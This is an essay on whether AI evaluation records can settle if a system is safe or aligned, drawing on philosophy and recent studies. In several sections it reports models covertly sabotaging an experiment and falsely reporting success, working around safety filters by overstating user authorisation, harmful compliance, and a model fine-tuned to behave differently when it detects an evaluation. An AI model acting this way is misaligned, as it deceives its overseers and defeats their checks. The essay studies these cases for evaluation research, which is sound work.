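# Whether measured capabilities and behaviour settle if an AI system is "safe" or "aligned"

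## What AI evaluations measure and what "safe" and "aligned" say

AI evaluations test what AI systems can do and how they tend to act. Developers, government institutes and outside organisations run them before and after a system's release, and call the system "safe", "aligned" or "low risk" based on the results. People disagree about how far the results settle whether these labels are correct.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them further on extra examples) to sound warm and empathetic. The warm models scored about as well as their more reliable counterparts on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), but were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with users' false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. Someone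 choosing a health adviser from the benchmark scores alone would have had no reason to prefer one model to the other. A further test revealed the difference, so the study is evidence against relying on benchmarks. It leaves open the stronger claim, the determination thesis, that two systems with the same complete record of scores, transcripts and observed actions must receive the same verdict.

### Capability and propensity

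A system's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, illustrate the difference with a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. They define a capability, roughly, as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried.

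A test records only what a system did on that occasion, which may be less than it could do if it tried. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a case where the two differed widely. GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded 5% of the time on a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With it, the model succeeded 71% of the time on a single attempt, and every time when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that test results can set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound.

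In a typical capability test, evaluators give a model tasks and record its score, usually next to a human one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on virology questions that include images. The model scored 0.58 and human experts averaged 0.221, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Evaluators also run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

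To estimate how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm, assessors need to know the system's propensity to use it as well as the capability itself, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Propensities can be oddly specific. One recent system consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, and nobody noticed until after its release.

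Many propensity tests are questionnaires. The evaluator describes a situation, offers a few possible actions and records which one the model picks. In one scene from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which is built from text adventure games, a character holds the player at gunpoint and proposes an alliance; the options include accepting and pretending to accept. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that such answers reveal much about an agent, meaning a model that runs in a scaffold and acts through tools. They concede that their evidence is preliminary.

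Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, have given the distinction a mathematical form. They start from a standard formula in the theory of human testing, where the probability that a test-taker succeeds on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve. When ability equals difficulty the chance of success is one half, and more ability always helps. Propensities behave differently, since a system can have too much of one as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two such curves:

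P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the propensity, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of the band in which the system does well, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band. As b₂ goes to infinity, the last factor approaches 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

Their example for risk aversion is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a system does badly if it is timid and takes the certain $10, or reckless and takes the 1% chance. The researchers estimate the θ that best explains many right and wrong choices of this kind. They tried the method on six families of language models, whose propensities they deliberately raised and lowered. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and propensity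 together predicted it better than either alone.

That is good evidence that evaluators can measure a propensity. It is weaker evidence that they can measure the ones that matter for safety, because the four in the experiment were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and a tendency to speak with authority about things one does not know. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more traits, partly because the European Union's code of practice for AI calls for considering propensities.

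### Attacks, simulations and real use

Red-teaming is the attempt to provoke bad behaviour from a system. A red team can adapt its attacks to the system it is testing, which a fixed benchmark cannot do, and it reports which attacks worked and how much effort found nothing. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for finding flaws, without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a system's safeguards generally. It also reported that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in brief initial testing. The number of hours spent without success is evidently not a reliable measure of how well a system resists attack. Bengio and colleagues argue that results depend on who is on the red team, how many rounds of attack it gets and which tools the model can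 use, and that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low.

In a simulated agent scenario, evaluators build a fictional workplace, give the model a job in it and observe what it does. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used an automated auditor to run such scenarios on models from six developers. In one, an AI company assigns the model to a research project and schedules an experiment despite the model's objections. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found that the training program would load a local file without checking it, planted a file full of zeros for it to load so that the experiment would do nothing, and reported a successful run. It admitted the change only when questioned directly.

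The method records a transcript, including the model's written reasoning, and a label. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times per model and had another model, GPT-5.5, sort each transcript into a category such as "covert sabotage". Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. The other models together interfered covertly once in 220 runs, although many of them blocked or altered the experiment openly. The researchers warn against reading this as a ranking. They were looking for failures and had tuned the scenario against certain models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's low rate may only mean that they had not found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

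Monitoring is the only method that records what a model did in real use rather than in invented scenarios. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Together with some very rare related cases, this behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Monitoring can reveal only behaviour that arose from what users happened to ask for and that the monitor could recognise.

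### The bare model and the product

A score also depends on exactly what the evaluators tested. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output, but different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone, and separate AI systems called classifiers check its exchanges with users for signs of misuse. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the same arrangement for the 5.2 models.

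Classifiers can drastically change test results. At the June launch, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Fable 5, which has the same weights, made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking because the classifiers blocked it. Those tests did not include attempts to get around the classifiers. Both results are correct, but the first bears on what a thief who stole the weights could do with them, and the second on what an ordinary customer gets.

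Anthropic chooses between the two configurations depending on the question, and states in its system card which one it tested. For some biological tests it used another version, an earlier "helpful-only" model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators remove the propensity to refuse because a refusal can look like an inability and so hide a capability.

### What the verdicts claim

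Bengio and colleagues define an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. "Unlikely" needs a standard, and in practice "safe" usually means that the risk is acceptable. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and somebody has to decide how much risk to tolerate. This is explicit in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of use. Calling a system "low risk" also depends on such a standard, though less visibly.

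"Aligned" usually means that the system pursues what it should, and people have spelled that out in several ways:

- A system is aligned if its behaviour matches a published specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude.
- A system is aligned if it is trying to do what its user or operator wants, whether or not it succeeds.
- A system is aligned if it has good values, or, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young put it, to the extent that its goals agree with a set of human values or preferences.
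- A system is aligned if its propensities would not lead it to cause harm even in novel situations, which is the condition Barnett and Thiergart set.

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, instead treats misalignment as a property of a specific computation that a model performs in a given context.

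The choice of standard affects how a transcript is judged. In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company. On his instructions it sends 11 investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had told him not to send without her approval, and later it replaces the line in the accounts that records a $35,000 transfer to him. GPT-5.5 did well by the standard of doing what the user wants, but badly by the standard of good values. Those verdicts are reversed in a different run, where the same model warned the investors while Marcus was away, although he had told it to stop acting. Lynch and colleagues call the first pattern "harmful compliance" and reserve "agentic misalignment" for a model that pursues its own motivation against instructions. Judging a model against its developer's specification is harder for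 Gemini, because Google has published none comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The researchers therefore used Claude's constitution for points of reference when discussing Gemini's sabotage.

### From test to release

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how a developer will manage risk as its models improve, typically by naming capability thresholds and the precautions required at each. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons.

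The results then go into two types of document. A system card accompanies a model's release and sets out the model's test results, safeguards and deployment decisions. A risk report covers all of a developer's models at a given date and gives an argument for their overall level of risk, based on their capabilities, the ways they might cause harm and the precautions in place. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried out the risk report format in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They judged the risk to be "very low, but not fully negligible" and published the report with an internal review and one by METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic issued its first risk report under its current policy in February 2026.

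Anthropic's decision on the known-weapons threshold shows how test results lead to a verdict. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long virology tasks on which it had decided to treat any score above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. The model also beat the experts on the virology questions. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. It met all the criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens, and even "low concern" required all 10, though Anthropic doubts that this test reveals much about real biology. Anthropic concluded from these mixed results that the model may cross the threshold and that it is hard to be fully confident either way. It therefore treated the threshold as crossed, applied the matching precautions (classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty, security against theft of the weights) and judged the remaining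 catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". It released Fable 5.1 generally and Mythos 5.1 to vetted users.

The scores fed into that verdict, but Anthropic also had to choose the 0.80 threshold, decide how much a flawed test should count, err on the side of caution about a doubtful capability and estimate how well the precautions would work. Assessors sometimes rely on an earlier verdict instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts its argument on alignment risk from the judgement that Fable 5 posed very low risk, then adds that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new worrying traits. Any error in the judgement about Fable 5 would therefore carry over to the assessment of Opus 5.

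Outsiders can do little to check these steps before a release. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It also acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what makes a good risk assessment.

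## What it would mean for measurements to fix a verdict

The determination thesis is what philosophers call a supervenience claim. One set of properties supervenes on another if no two things can differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, because these supervene on the arrangement of the molecules. But El Greco did not paint it, and it would sell for much less, because authorship and price depend partly on things outside the canvas.

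Write M(x) for the measurement record of a system x, and V(x) for the verdict on it. The determination thesis is then:

For any two possible systems x and y, if M(x) = M(y), then V(x) = V(y).

Under this thesis, systems with the same record must get the same verdict, but two safe systems may still have very different records. The thesis also gives no rule for deriving a verdict from a record. Taken literally, it implies that all untested systems get the same verdict, because they all have the same empty record, so a defender would presumably limit it to systems with a long record.

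The word "possible" makes the thesis much stronger than a correlation. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scores models from 1 to 5 on 37 behaviours and calls the results alignment scores. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, and a single common factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation. The paper suggests that a model's general score might therefore predict how it would do on untested behaviours. That may be a useful prediction about the models people currently build. But the determination thesis allows no exceptions, so one possible pair of systems with the same record and different verdicts would refute it.

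The philosopher R. M. Hare used supervenience in 1952 to explain how words like "good" work. In one of his examples, as Franzén's *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience* presents it, if St Francis is a good man, then any man exactly like him in every non-evaluative respect must also be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* adapts another of Hare's examples, in which someone calls one act right and another wrong while insisting that the two are alike in every other way. This would puzzle his listeners, and they might suspect him of misusing the words.

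"Safe" and "aligned" are also evaluative words, so an assessor who applies them to one system but not to another should explain how the two differ. But Hare's argument held fixed everything non-evaluative about St Francis, and a measurement record covers far less of a system. Few people would think that two men must be equally good because they gave the same answers in an interview.

### Five possible bases

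Adding to the base weakens the thesis. Each row of the table below adds something to the base in the row above, so a counterexample to the thesis for one row is also a counterexample for every row above it.

| Base | What a counterexample would look like |
| --- | --- |
| The measurement record | Two systems with the same scores, transcripts and observed actions, only one of which is safe or aligned |
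| Behaviour on every possible input | Two systems that would respond identically to anything, but deserve different verdicts because they work differently inside |
| Internal computation | Two exact copies that deserve different verdicts because of something outside them |
| The deployment setting | Two exact copies in matching settings, on which two assessors reach different verdicts without either making a mistake |
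| The assessor's standards | The same again, with both assessors applying the same standards |

Two imaginary programs, Alder and Birch, receive a company's invoices and either pay them or hold them for a human to check. Evaluators send both programs the same 1,000 invoices, of which 100 are fraudulent. Both pay the 900 honest ones and hold the rest, and they give the same explanations word for word.

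Suppose that Birch, unlike Alder, pays any invoice with a certain 12-digit code in its reference line, however suspicious the rest of it looks. None of the test invoices had the code, and the two programs' records are identical. But anyone who knows the code can rob Birch's owner, so the record does not fix whether a program is safe. The programs differ in a disposition, and a program can have a disposition that it never displays. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a vase is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. More testing would make a hidden difference less likely, but no finite set of tests covers every input.

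Without the code, the two programs would treat every possible invoice in the same way, but they would still work differently. Alder holds an invoice if it looks fraudulent. Birch is just as good at spotting fraud, but holds a fraudulent invoice only if it calculates that an auditor would notice the payment. A bug makes that calculation return "yes" every time. An assessor who cares only about losses from the current programs has no reason to distinguish them, but one who cares about goals may well call Birch misaligned, since only the bug stops it from paying fraudulent invoices when an auditor seems unlikely to notice. The difference also matters to anyone who plans to update the software, because fixing the bug would allow those payments.

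In the next case, Birch is an exact copy of Alder, and both mistakenly pay one fraudulent invoice in 5,000. Alder works for a firm where a clerk approves every large payment. Birch has sole control of its firm's account and accepts invoices from anyone. The same mistake would take up a few minutes of the clerk's time at the first firm, but could lose the second firm its savings. Safety is then what the philosopher McKitrick calls an extrinsic disposition, which an object can have even if a perfect duplicate lacks it. Seungbae Park reports this definition before proposing a different account of dispositions. Similarly, a key loses its power to open a certain door when somebody changes the lock.

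A setting can be as large as a society. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that even successfully aligned systems do not necessarily make a society safe, because harm can come from the way AI systems, people and institutions interact. If that is right, whether a system is "safe" may depend on more facts than whether it is "aligned", and evidence that settles whether it is aligned may not settle whether it is safe.

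Now suppose the two copies run in identical firms, each of which can expect to lose $2,000 a year to fraud. An insurer that tolerates losses of up to $5,000 calls Alder safe, while a regulator with a limit of $1,000 calls Birch unsafe. The insurer and the regulator agree on every fact about the programs and the firms. Arguably they don't contradict each other, since each uses "safe" to mean that losses fall within a different limit.

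Finally, the insurer and the regulator could share the same limit, evidence and rules for weighing that evidence. If they still disagreed, one of them would have made a mistake, unless their shared standard was vague enough to allow both answers. With a base this wide, the thesis is very plausible but not very informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ethical supervenience becomes trivial once the base contains every property, because any ethical difference is then a difference in the base. The claim that measurements fix verdicts is interesting only if the base is much narrower than that.

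### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that identical behaviour can deserve different verdicts. His target is a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. A machine might pass by luck or because the judge is gullible, so Block considers an improved definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This change corresponds to moving from the first base in the table to the second.

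He then describes a machine that meets the definition. Only finitely many strings of sentences are short enough for a person to type in an hour. A very large team of programmers goes through them all and stores in the machine those that read as conversations in which the second speaker's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far, and continues in the same way.

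For an hour, this machine will respond sensibly to anything, but Block holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He allows that Martians with minds very different from ours could be intelligent, and claims only that at least one kind of processing rules intelligence out.

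One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block roughly estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That makes 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the definition is a claim about the concept of intelligence. This is a good reply to someone who offers a definition, but it is much weaker against someone who claims only that, among systems people can build, those that behave alike in every situation deserve the same verdict.

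Another objection is that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with the story of Jones, who seems to be a genius while playing two chess grandmasters at once, but is copying each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other. People who find this out stop treating the games as evidence of Jones's intelligence, but they haven't changed what they mean by "intelligent".

### From "intelligent" to "safe" and "aligned"

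Block's argument works only if the verdict depends on how the behaviour comes about. The story of Jones supports that premise for "intelligent", but does not automatically support it for other words.

It is hard to argue that two chatbots with the same outputs could differ in safety, because a chatbot does harm mostly through its output. If a lookup table and an ordinary language model give a poisoner the same recipe, the harm is the same. To reach different verdicts on the two, an assessor must count more than responses to inputs as part of safety, such as what happens when a developer modifies the system. Further training on a few examples can change a language model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, whereas editing a lookup table changes only the edited entries.

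Whether measurements settle if a system is "aligned" depends on how the word is defined. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values current AI systems have, if any. Much research therefore uses "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" as its working definition of alignment. On that definition, two systems that behave identically on every input are equally aligned, provided the same people intend the same things for both. If alignment instead requires having the right goals, the argument that behaviour doesn't settle alignment needs the premise that two systems can behave identically and still have different goals.

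Before Block, philosophers had a simpler example for that premise, the perfect pretender, whose behaviour never reveals what it feels or wants. Block accepts that such cases refute attempts to define pain, belief or desire by behaviour. He needed the lookup table because they do not refute behavioural definitions of intelligence. It seems that anyone who could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would have to be intelligent. Good goals are more like desires than like intelligence, since a system could be clever enough to act exactly as a well-meaning one would without sharing its goals.

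Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a mathematical argument that points the same way. They describe an agent by two things. The reward function R assigns a value to each action in each state, and so represents what the agent wants. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which is a complete rule for what the agent does in every state. Together they satisfy

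p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer who knows the whole policy π still cannot work out the reward function R, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner produces π whatever reward function it receives.

That planner is artificial, but there is a more troubling one. Define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

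−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

An agent that competently pursues R therefore acts exactly like one that wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action for getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because the reversed pair of goal and decision rule is about as simple as the original. An observer has to make assumptions about what the agent is likely to want or how rational it is, and those assumptions cannot be derived from the behaviour itself.

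The theorem is about what an observer can infer from behaviour alone. It does not prove that two agents with the same policy could have different goals. Someone who thinks that having a goal is just behaving in a certain pattern can accept the mathematics and still deny that this is possible. The theorem also does not settle whether looking inside a system would help an observer identify its goals.

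Inference is also hard in practice. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports an attempt to identify the belief systems of artificial agents from hundreds of thousands of their decisions. Accuracy was only 34%, even though the researchers controlled the agents and knew their true profiles. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because a better method might be more accurate on the same decisions.

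### Being safe and being justifiably called safe

The "must" in the determination thesis can be understood in two ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Klagge distinguished supervenience between properties from supervenience in judgements. Under the second kind of thesis, anyone who judges two cases differently while believing that they have the same base makes a mistake. The mistake might be that one of the judgements is false or unjustified.

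Suppose that, in the version of the example with the secret code, an assessor has seen only the test results for Alder and Birch and calls both programs safe. The verdict on Birch is false, but the results support it exactly as well as they support the verdict on Alder, so it would be arbitrary to pass one program and fail the other on that evidence. The thesis is therefore false if it is about which systems are safe, but hard to deny if it is about what an assessor with fixed standards may conclude from the record alone. Real assessors usually have other evidence too, such as how a developer trained the system, and this can justify different verdicts on systems with the same record.

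*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sketches an argument that an AI system will not autonomously pursue courses of action that could lead to egregious harm, even though it is able to. A safety case of this kind can fail to justify the verdict even if the system never harms anyone.

David Manheim's blog post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* led to a long discussion of this distinction. Manheim starts from engineering, where verifying a system means checking it against requirements it could fail to meet. A metal rod, for example, may be rated for a certain load, time and temperature range, so testers can find that it passes for one use and fails for another. Language models have no comparable specification. Manheim concludes that exploring or verifying a model's safety is meaningless without a safety standard, and that a model is unsafe if its developer releases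 it without both stating its safe uses and verifying that it meets a relevant standard.

A commenter replied with another example of a rod. Suppose somebody wants to use a rod in a car, and it meets the safety standard for that purpose. If nobody had ever written a standard, the car would be exactly as safe, because the rod would be just as strong. But relying on the rod would be less wise, because the builder would have less reason to believe it was strong enough. The commenter thought that using it without a standard would be "quite dumb".

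Another commenter pointed out that there is no explicit standard for whether a grizzly bear is safe, although it makes sense to talk about the situations in which one is. The commenter added that nobody needs a specification to see that something is unsafe if it kills 99% of life on Earth over ten years. Manheim answered that people who can say this do have an idea of what failure would be. He was objecting to people who call a model safe without any such idea, which he compared to calling it "qwrgz". He accepted that some things are safe or unsafe whether or not anyone knows it, and suggested a weaker title, roughly that nobody can claim a system is safe in some respect without being able to say what being unsafe in that respect would mean.

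The weaker claim seems right insofar as a verdict needs content, though a rough idea of the harm may be enough. Hansson (2006) makes a similar demand in *Safe Design* by asking "safe against what?" Engineers normally have to make sure that a bridge will not collapse. People also dive from bridges, throw things at passing ships and use dark corners for crime, but designers have not traditionally been responsible for most of this. Two people can agree on all the facts about a bridge and still disagree about whether it is safe, because they have different dangers in mind.

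Möller (2005), however, argues in *Analysing Safety* that every evaluation of risk is an estimate, that gaps in knowledge belong in the concept of safety itself, and that a strictly objective concept of safety is unattainable. On this view, the rod without a standard might really be less safe if the missing standard means that people know less about the rod.

Hansson gives sensible advice that seems to support Möller's concept of safety but does not require it. In his example, a shipbuilder designs a supposedly unsinkable ship, and the calculations show that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should include them anyway, because the calculations may be wrong. But if two ships are identical and a second team has checked the calculations for only one, the same storm will sink both or neither. The check gives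 passengers a better reason to board that ship, but it does not affect how well the ship floats.

What counts as a good enough reason may also vary from person to person. Chen (2025), in *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism*, imagines a car buyer, John, who has read the reviews and studied the crash tests, and says he knows his car is safe. Jeanine, who designed part of its safety system, says neither of them knows this, because neither understands how the whole car works. Chen argues that both can be right. To know that a car is safe, a person has to rule out the relevant ways it might fail, and more ways are relevant for a safety engineer than for a buyer. The same crash tests can therefore be enough for John but not for Jeanine. They may still disagree about whose standard is better, and Chen thinks people are inclined to prefer the stricter one when lives are at stake.

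## Why a clean test record fits more than one kind of system

Birch, the imaginary invoice program with a secret code, handled all 1,000 test invoices correctly and was still unsafe. The argument behind the example applies to any system that people assess by watching what it does:

1. Evaluators test a system on finitely many inputs.
2. Many different dispositions lead to the same behaviour on those inputs.
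3. Some of these dispositions lead to different behaviour on other inputs, and the difference affects whether the system is safe or aligned.
4. Therefore, systems that deserve different verdicts can have the same clean record.

Simple devices can be tested exhaustively. A circuit with ten on-off switches, for example, has only 1,024 settings. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 strings of 20 words, and language models accept far longer inputs. Many different rules also agree on any finite list of cases, as long as the systems are flexible enough to treat tested and untested inputs differently.

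People who accept all this can still disagree about how often training produces a system that behaves well on the tested inputs and badly elsewhere. The argument shows only that such a system is possible. That is enough to refute the determination thesis, but not for an assessor to decide how much confidence a clean record deserves.

### A theorem about what tests cannot identify

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, gives a formal version of the argument. An evaluation is a finite procedure that lets evaluators observe a set H of interaction histories, which are sequences of inputs and responses. An alignment hypothesis θ describes how a system would act in every situation, perhaps because of a goal it has or a rule it follows. Each hypothesis comes with a policy

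π(a | h, z),

which is the probability that the system takes action a after history h, given information z. Here z is anything the system can pick up about the evaluation, such as formatting that is typical of benchmarks. It need not identify the test with certainty.

A hypothesis is verifiable if no other hypothesis gives the same probability to every set of data D that the evaluation could produce. Now suppose that two hypotheses, θ and θ′, have policies π and π′ that agree throughout the evaluation,

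π(a | h, z) = π′(a | h, z) for every h in H and every z available during testing,

but differ on some histories outside H. Then

P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′) for every D,

and no rule for interpreting the data can tell the two apart. The proof takes a few lines, since systems that act identically during the evaluation generate the same data with the same probabilities. Running the evaluation a million times would not help, because a larger sample can only reveal a difference that exists.

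The result follows almost immediately from the assumption that such a pair exists, and Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that its components are well known in statistics and software testing. The proof also covers systems that can't recognise a test. Two systems with no information about the evaluation could satisfy the condition by accident, as Alder and Birch did. The ability to recognise tests matters because it can make a flaw harder to find. If a flaw has nothing to do with testing, evaluators who keep trying new kinds of input have some chance of finding it. But if a system behaves well whenever it detects a test, new tests will miss the flaw too, as long as they share the signs that gave away the old ones.

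To show that a real language model can have such a policy, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 1,500 examples. The model was trained to print a label meaning "refuse" when the instructions at the start of a conversation announced an evaluation, and a label meaning "comply" when they announced real use. On new prompts it chose the right label every time, so an evaluator who always announced an evaluation would have seen only the "refuse" label.

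When the announcements were reworded, the model printed the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%) and neither label in about two thirds. A tester who varied the wording would soon have noticed something odd. Santos-Grueiro argues that because ordinary fine-tuning produced this policy so easily, training's tendency to favour simple solutions does not reliably rule out such policies. That conclusion seems hasty, because the training rewarded exactly this policy, and a policy that is easy to teach deliberately may still rarely arise otherwise.

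Santos-Grueiro proposes a more modest way to interpret a pass. Let R be a reference class containing all the acceptable hypotheses. The indistinguishability set is then

I = {θ : for some θ′ in R, P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′) for every D}.

Passing an evaluation is evidence that a system belongs to a set containing every acceptable system and every unacceptable one that the evaluation cannot distinguish from an acceptable one. Better tests make this set smaller. For example, if a program misbehaves only when an invoice contains a particular code, adding an invoice with that code to the evaluation would exclude it, but a program that responds to a different code would still pass.

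Santos-Grueiro lists the theorem's limits. It covers only finite evaluations of behaviour, so evidence from inside a system might separate hypotheses that behavioural evidence can't. It also requires a broad enough range of possible systems. With a narrow range, a few observations can be enough to identify the right one, as two points on a graph are enough to identify a straight line. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that behavioural tests are useless or that a system that passes them is probably deceptive.

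### Arvan's date and the law of gravity

The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a much stronger conclusion in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He compares two functions a language model might have learned: to tell humans the truth, or to tell humans the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie to achieve its goals. All the data from before that date fit both functions, so Arvan concludes that no research could have established in time which one a model had learned. He applies this to research on a model's inner workings as well as to tests, because all such evidence comes from a tiny fraction of the situations a model could face. He calls alignment "a fool's errand" and thinks people can get adequate behaviour from AI only the way they get it from each other, through police, military and social practices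 that reward good conduct and deter bad.

An obvious reply is that if a conclusion failed whenever somebody could describe a rival hypothesis that fits the same data, no evidence would support any prediction. For example, the hypothesis that masses attract each other until January 1, 2030, and repel each other afterwards fits every experiment so far as well as the ordinary law of gravity does. Nobody concludes from this that physicists have no idea what gravity will do in 2030, or that it is pointless to build bridges. This standard would also rule out Arvan's own remedy, which relies on the prediction that incentives that have worked in the past will continue to work.

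The date in Arvan's example has passed without any AI taking power. That rules out his hypothesis, but anyone can write another with a later date. People could keep doing this endlessly, which is a good reason not to treat each such hypothesis as a serious possibility.

Physicists have no reason to suspect that gravity behaves differently when someone measures it, but there are reasons to suspect that an AI system behaves differently when someone tests it. Developers train models partly on how their behaviour looks to an observer, which rewards looking good as well as being good, and many models can distinguish tests from real use. How strongly a clean test record supports a verdict of safety therefore depends on how plausible the rival explanations are, which the record alone can't settle. A health inspector, for example, can ignore the theory that a restaurant will be clean until 2030 and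 filthy afterwards, but should take seriously the theory that it is clean only when the staff expect an inspection.

### What behaviour can still bound

With stronger assumptions, observers can guarantee some predictions about untested situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, ICML 2025) assumes that an agent has a model of how the world works and chooses whatever that model predicts will give the highest average utility. It also assumes that observers know what the agent is trying to maximise, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where people have observed it.

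The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In the data, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients, and treatment 0 works for half of them. A hospital now wants to use the AI for people who take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Which treatment will the AI prefer for them?

For the 40% who would have had that blood pressure anyway, the old results still apply. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment at that blood pressure, so a grounded AI could believe anything about them. It might expect treatment 1 to work for 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. Treatment 1's expected advantage could therefore be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points, so the observers can't rule out either choice.

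The prediction improves if the new environment resembles the old one. Let s be the share of patients who already had the relevant blood pressure. Let a be the share of all patients who had it and did well on treatment 1, and b the share who had it and did well on treatment 0. In this simple case, the result of Bellot and colleagues is that the observers can rule out treatment 0 exactly when

a − b > 1 − s.

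In the original example, a − b is 0.2 and 1 − s is 0.6, so the condition fails. If 90% of patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, a would be 0.9, b would be 0.45 and 1 − s would be 0.1. The difference of 0.45 would exceed 0.1, so the observers could be certain that the AI will not choose treatment 0. Observing the AI in several environments can tighten the bounds further.

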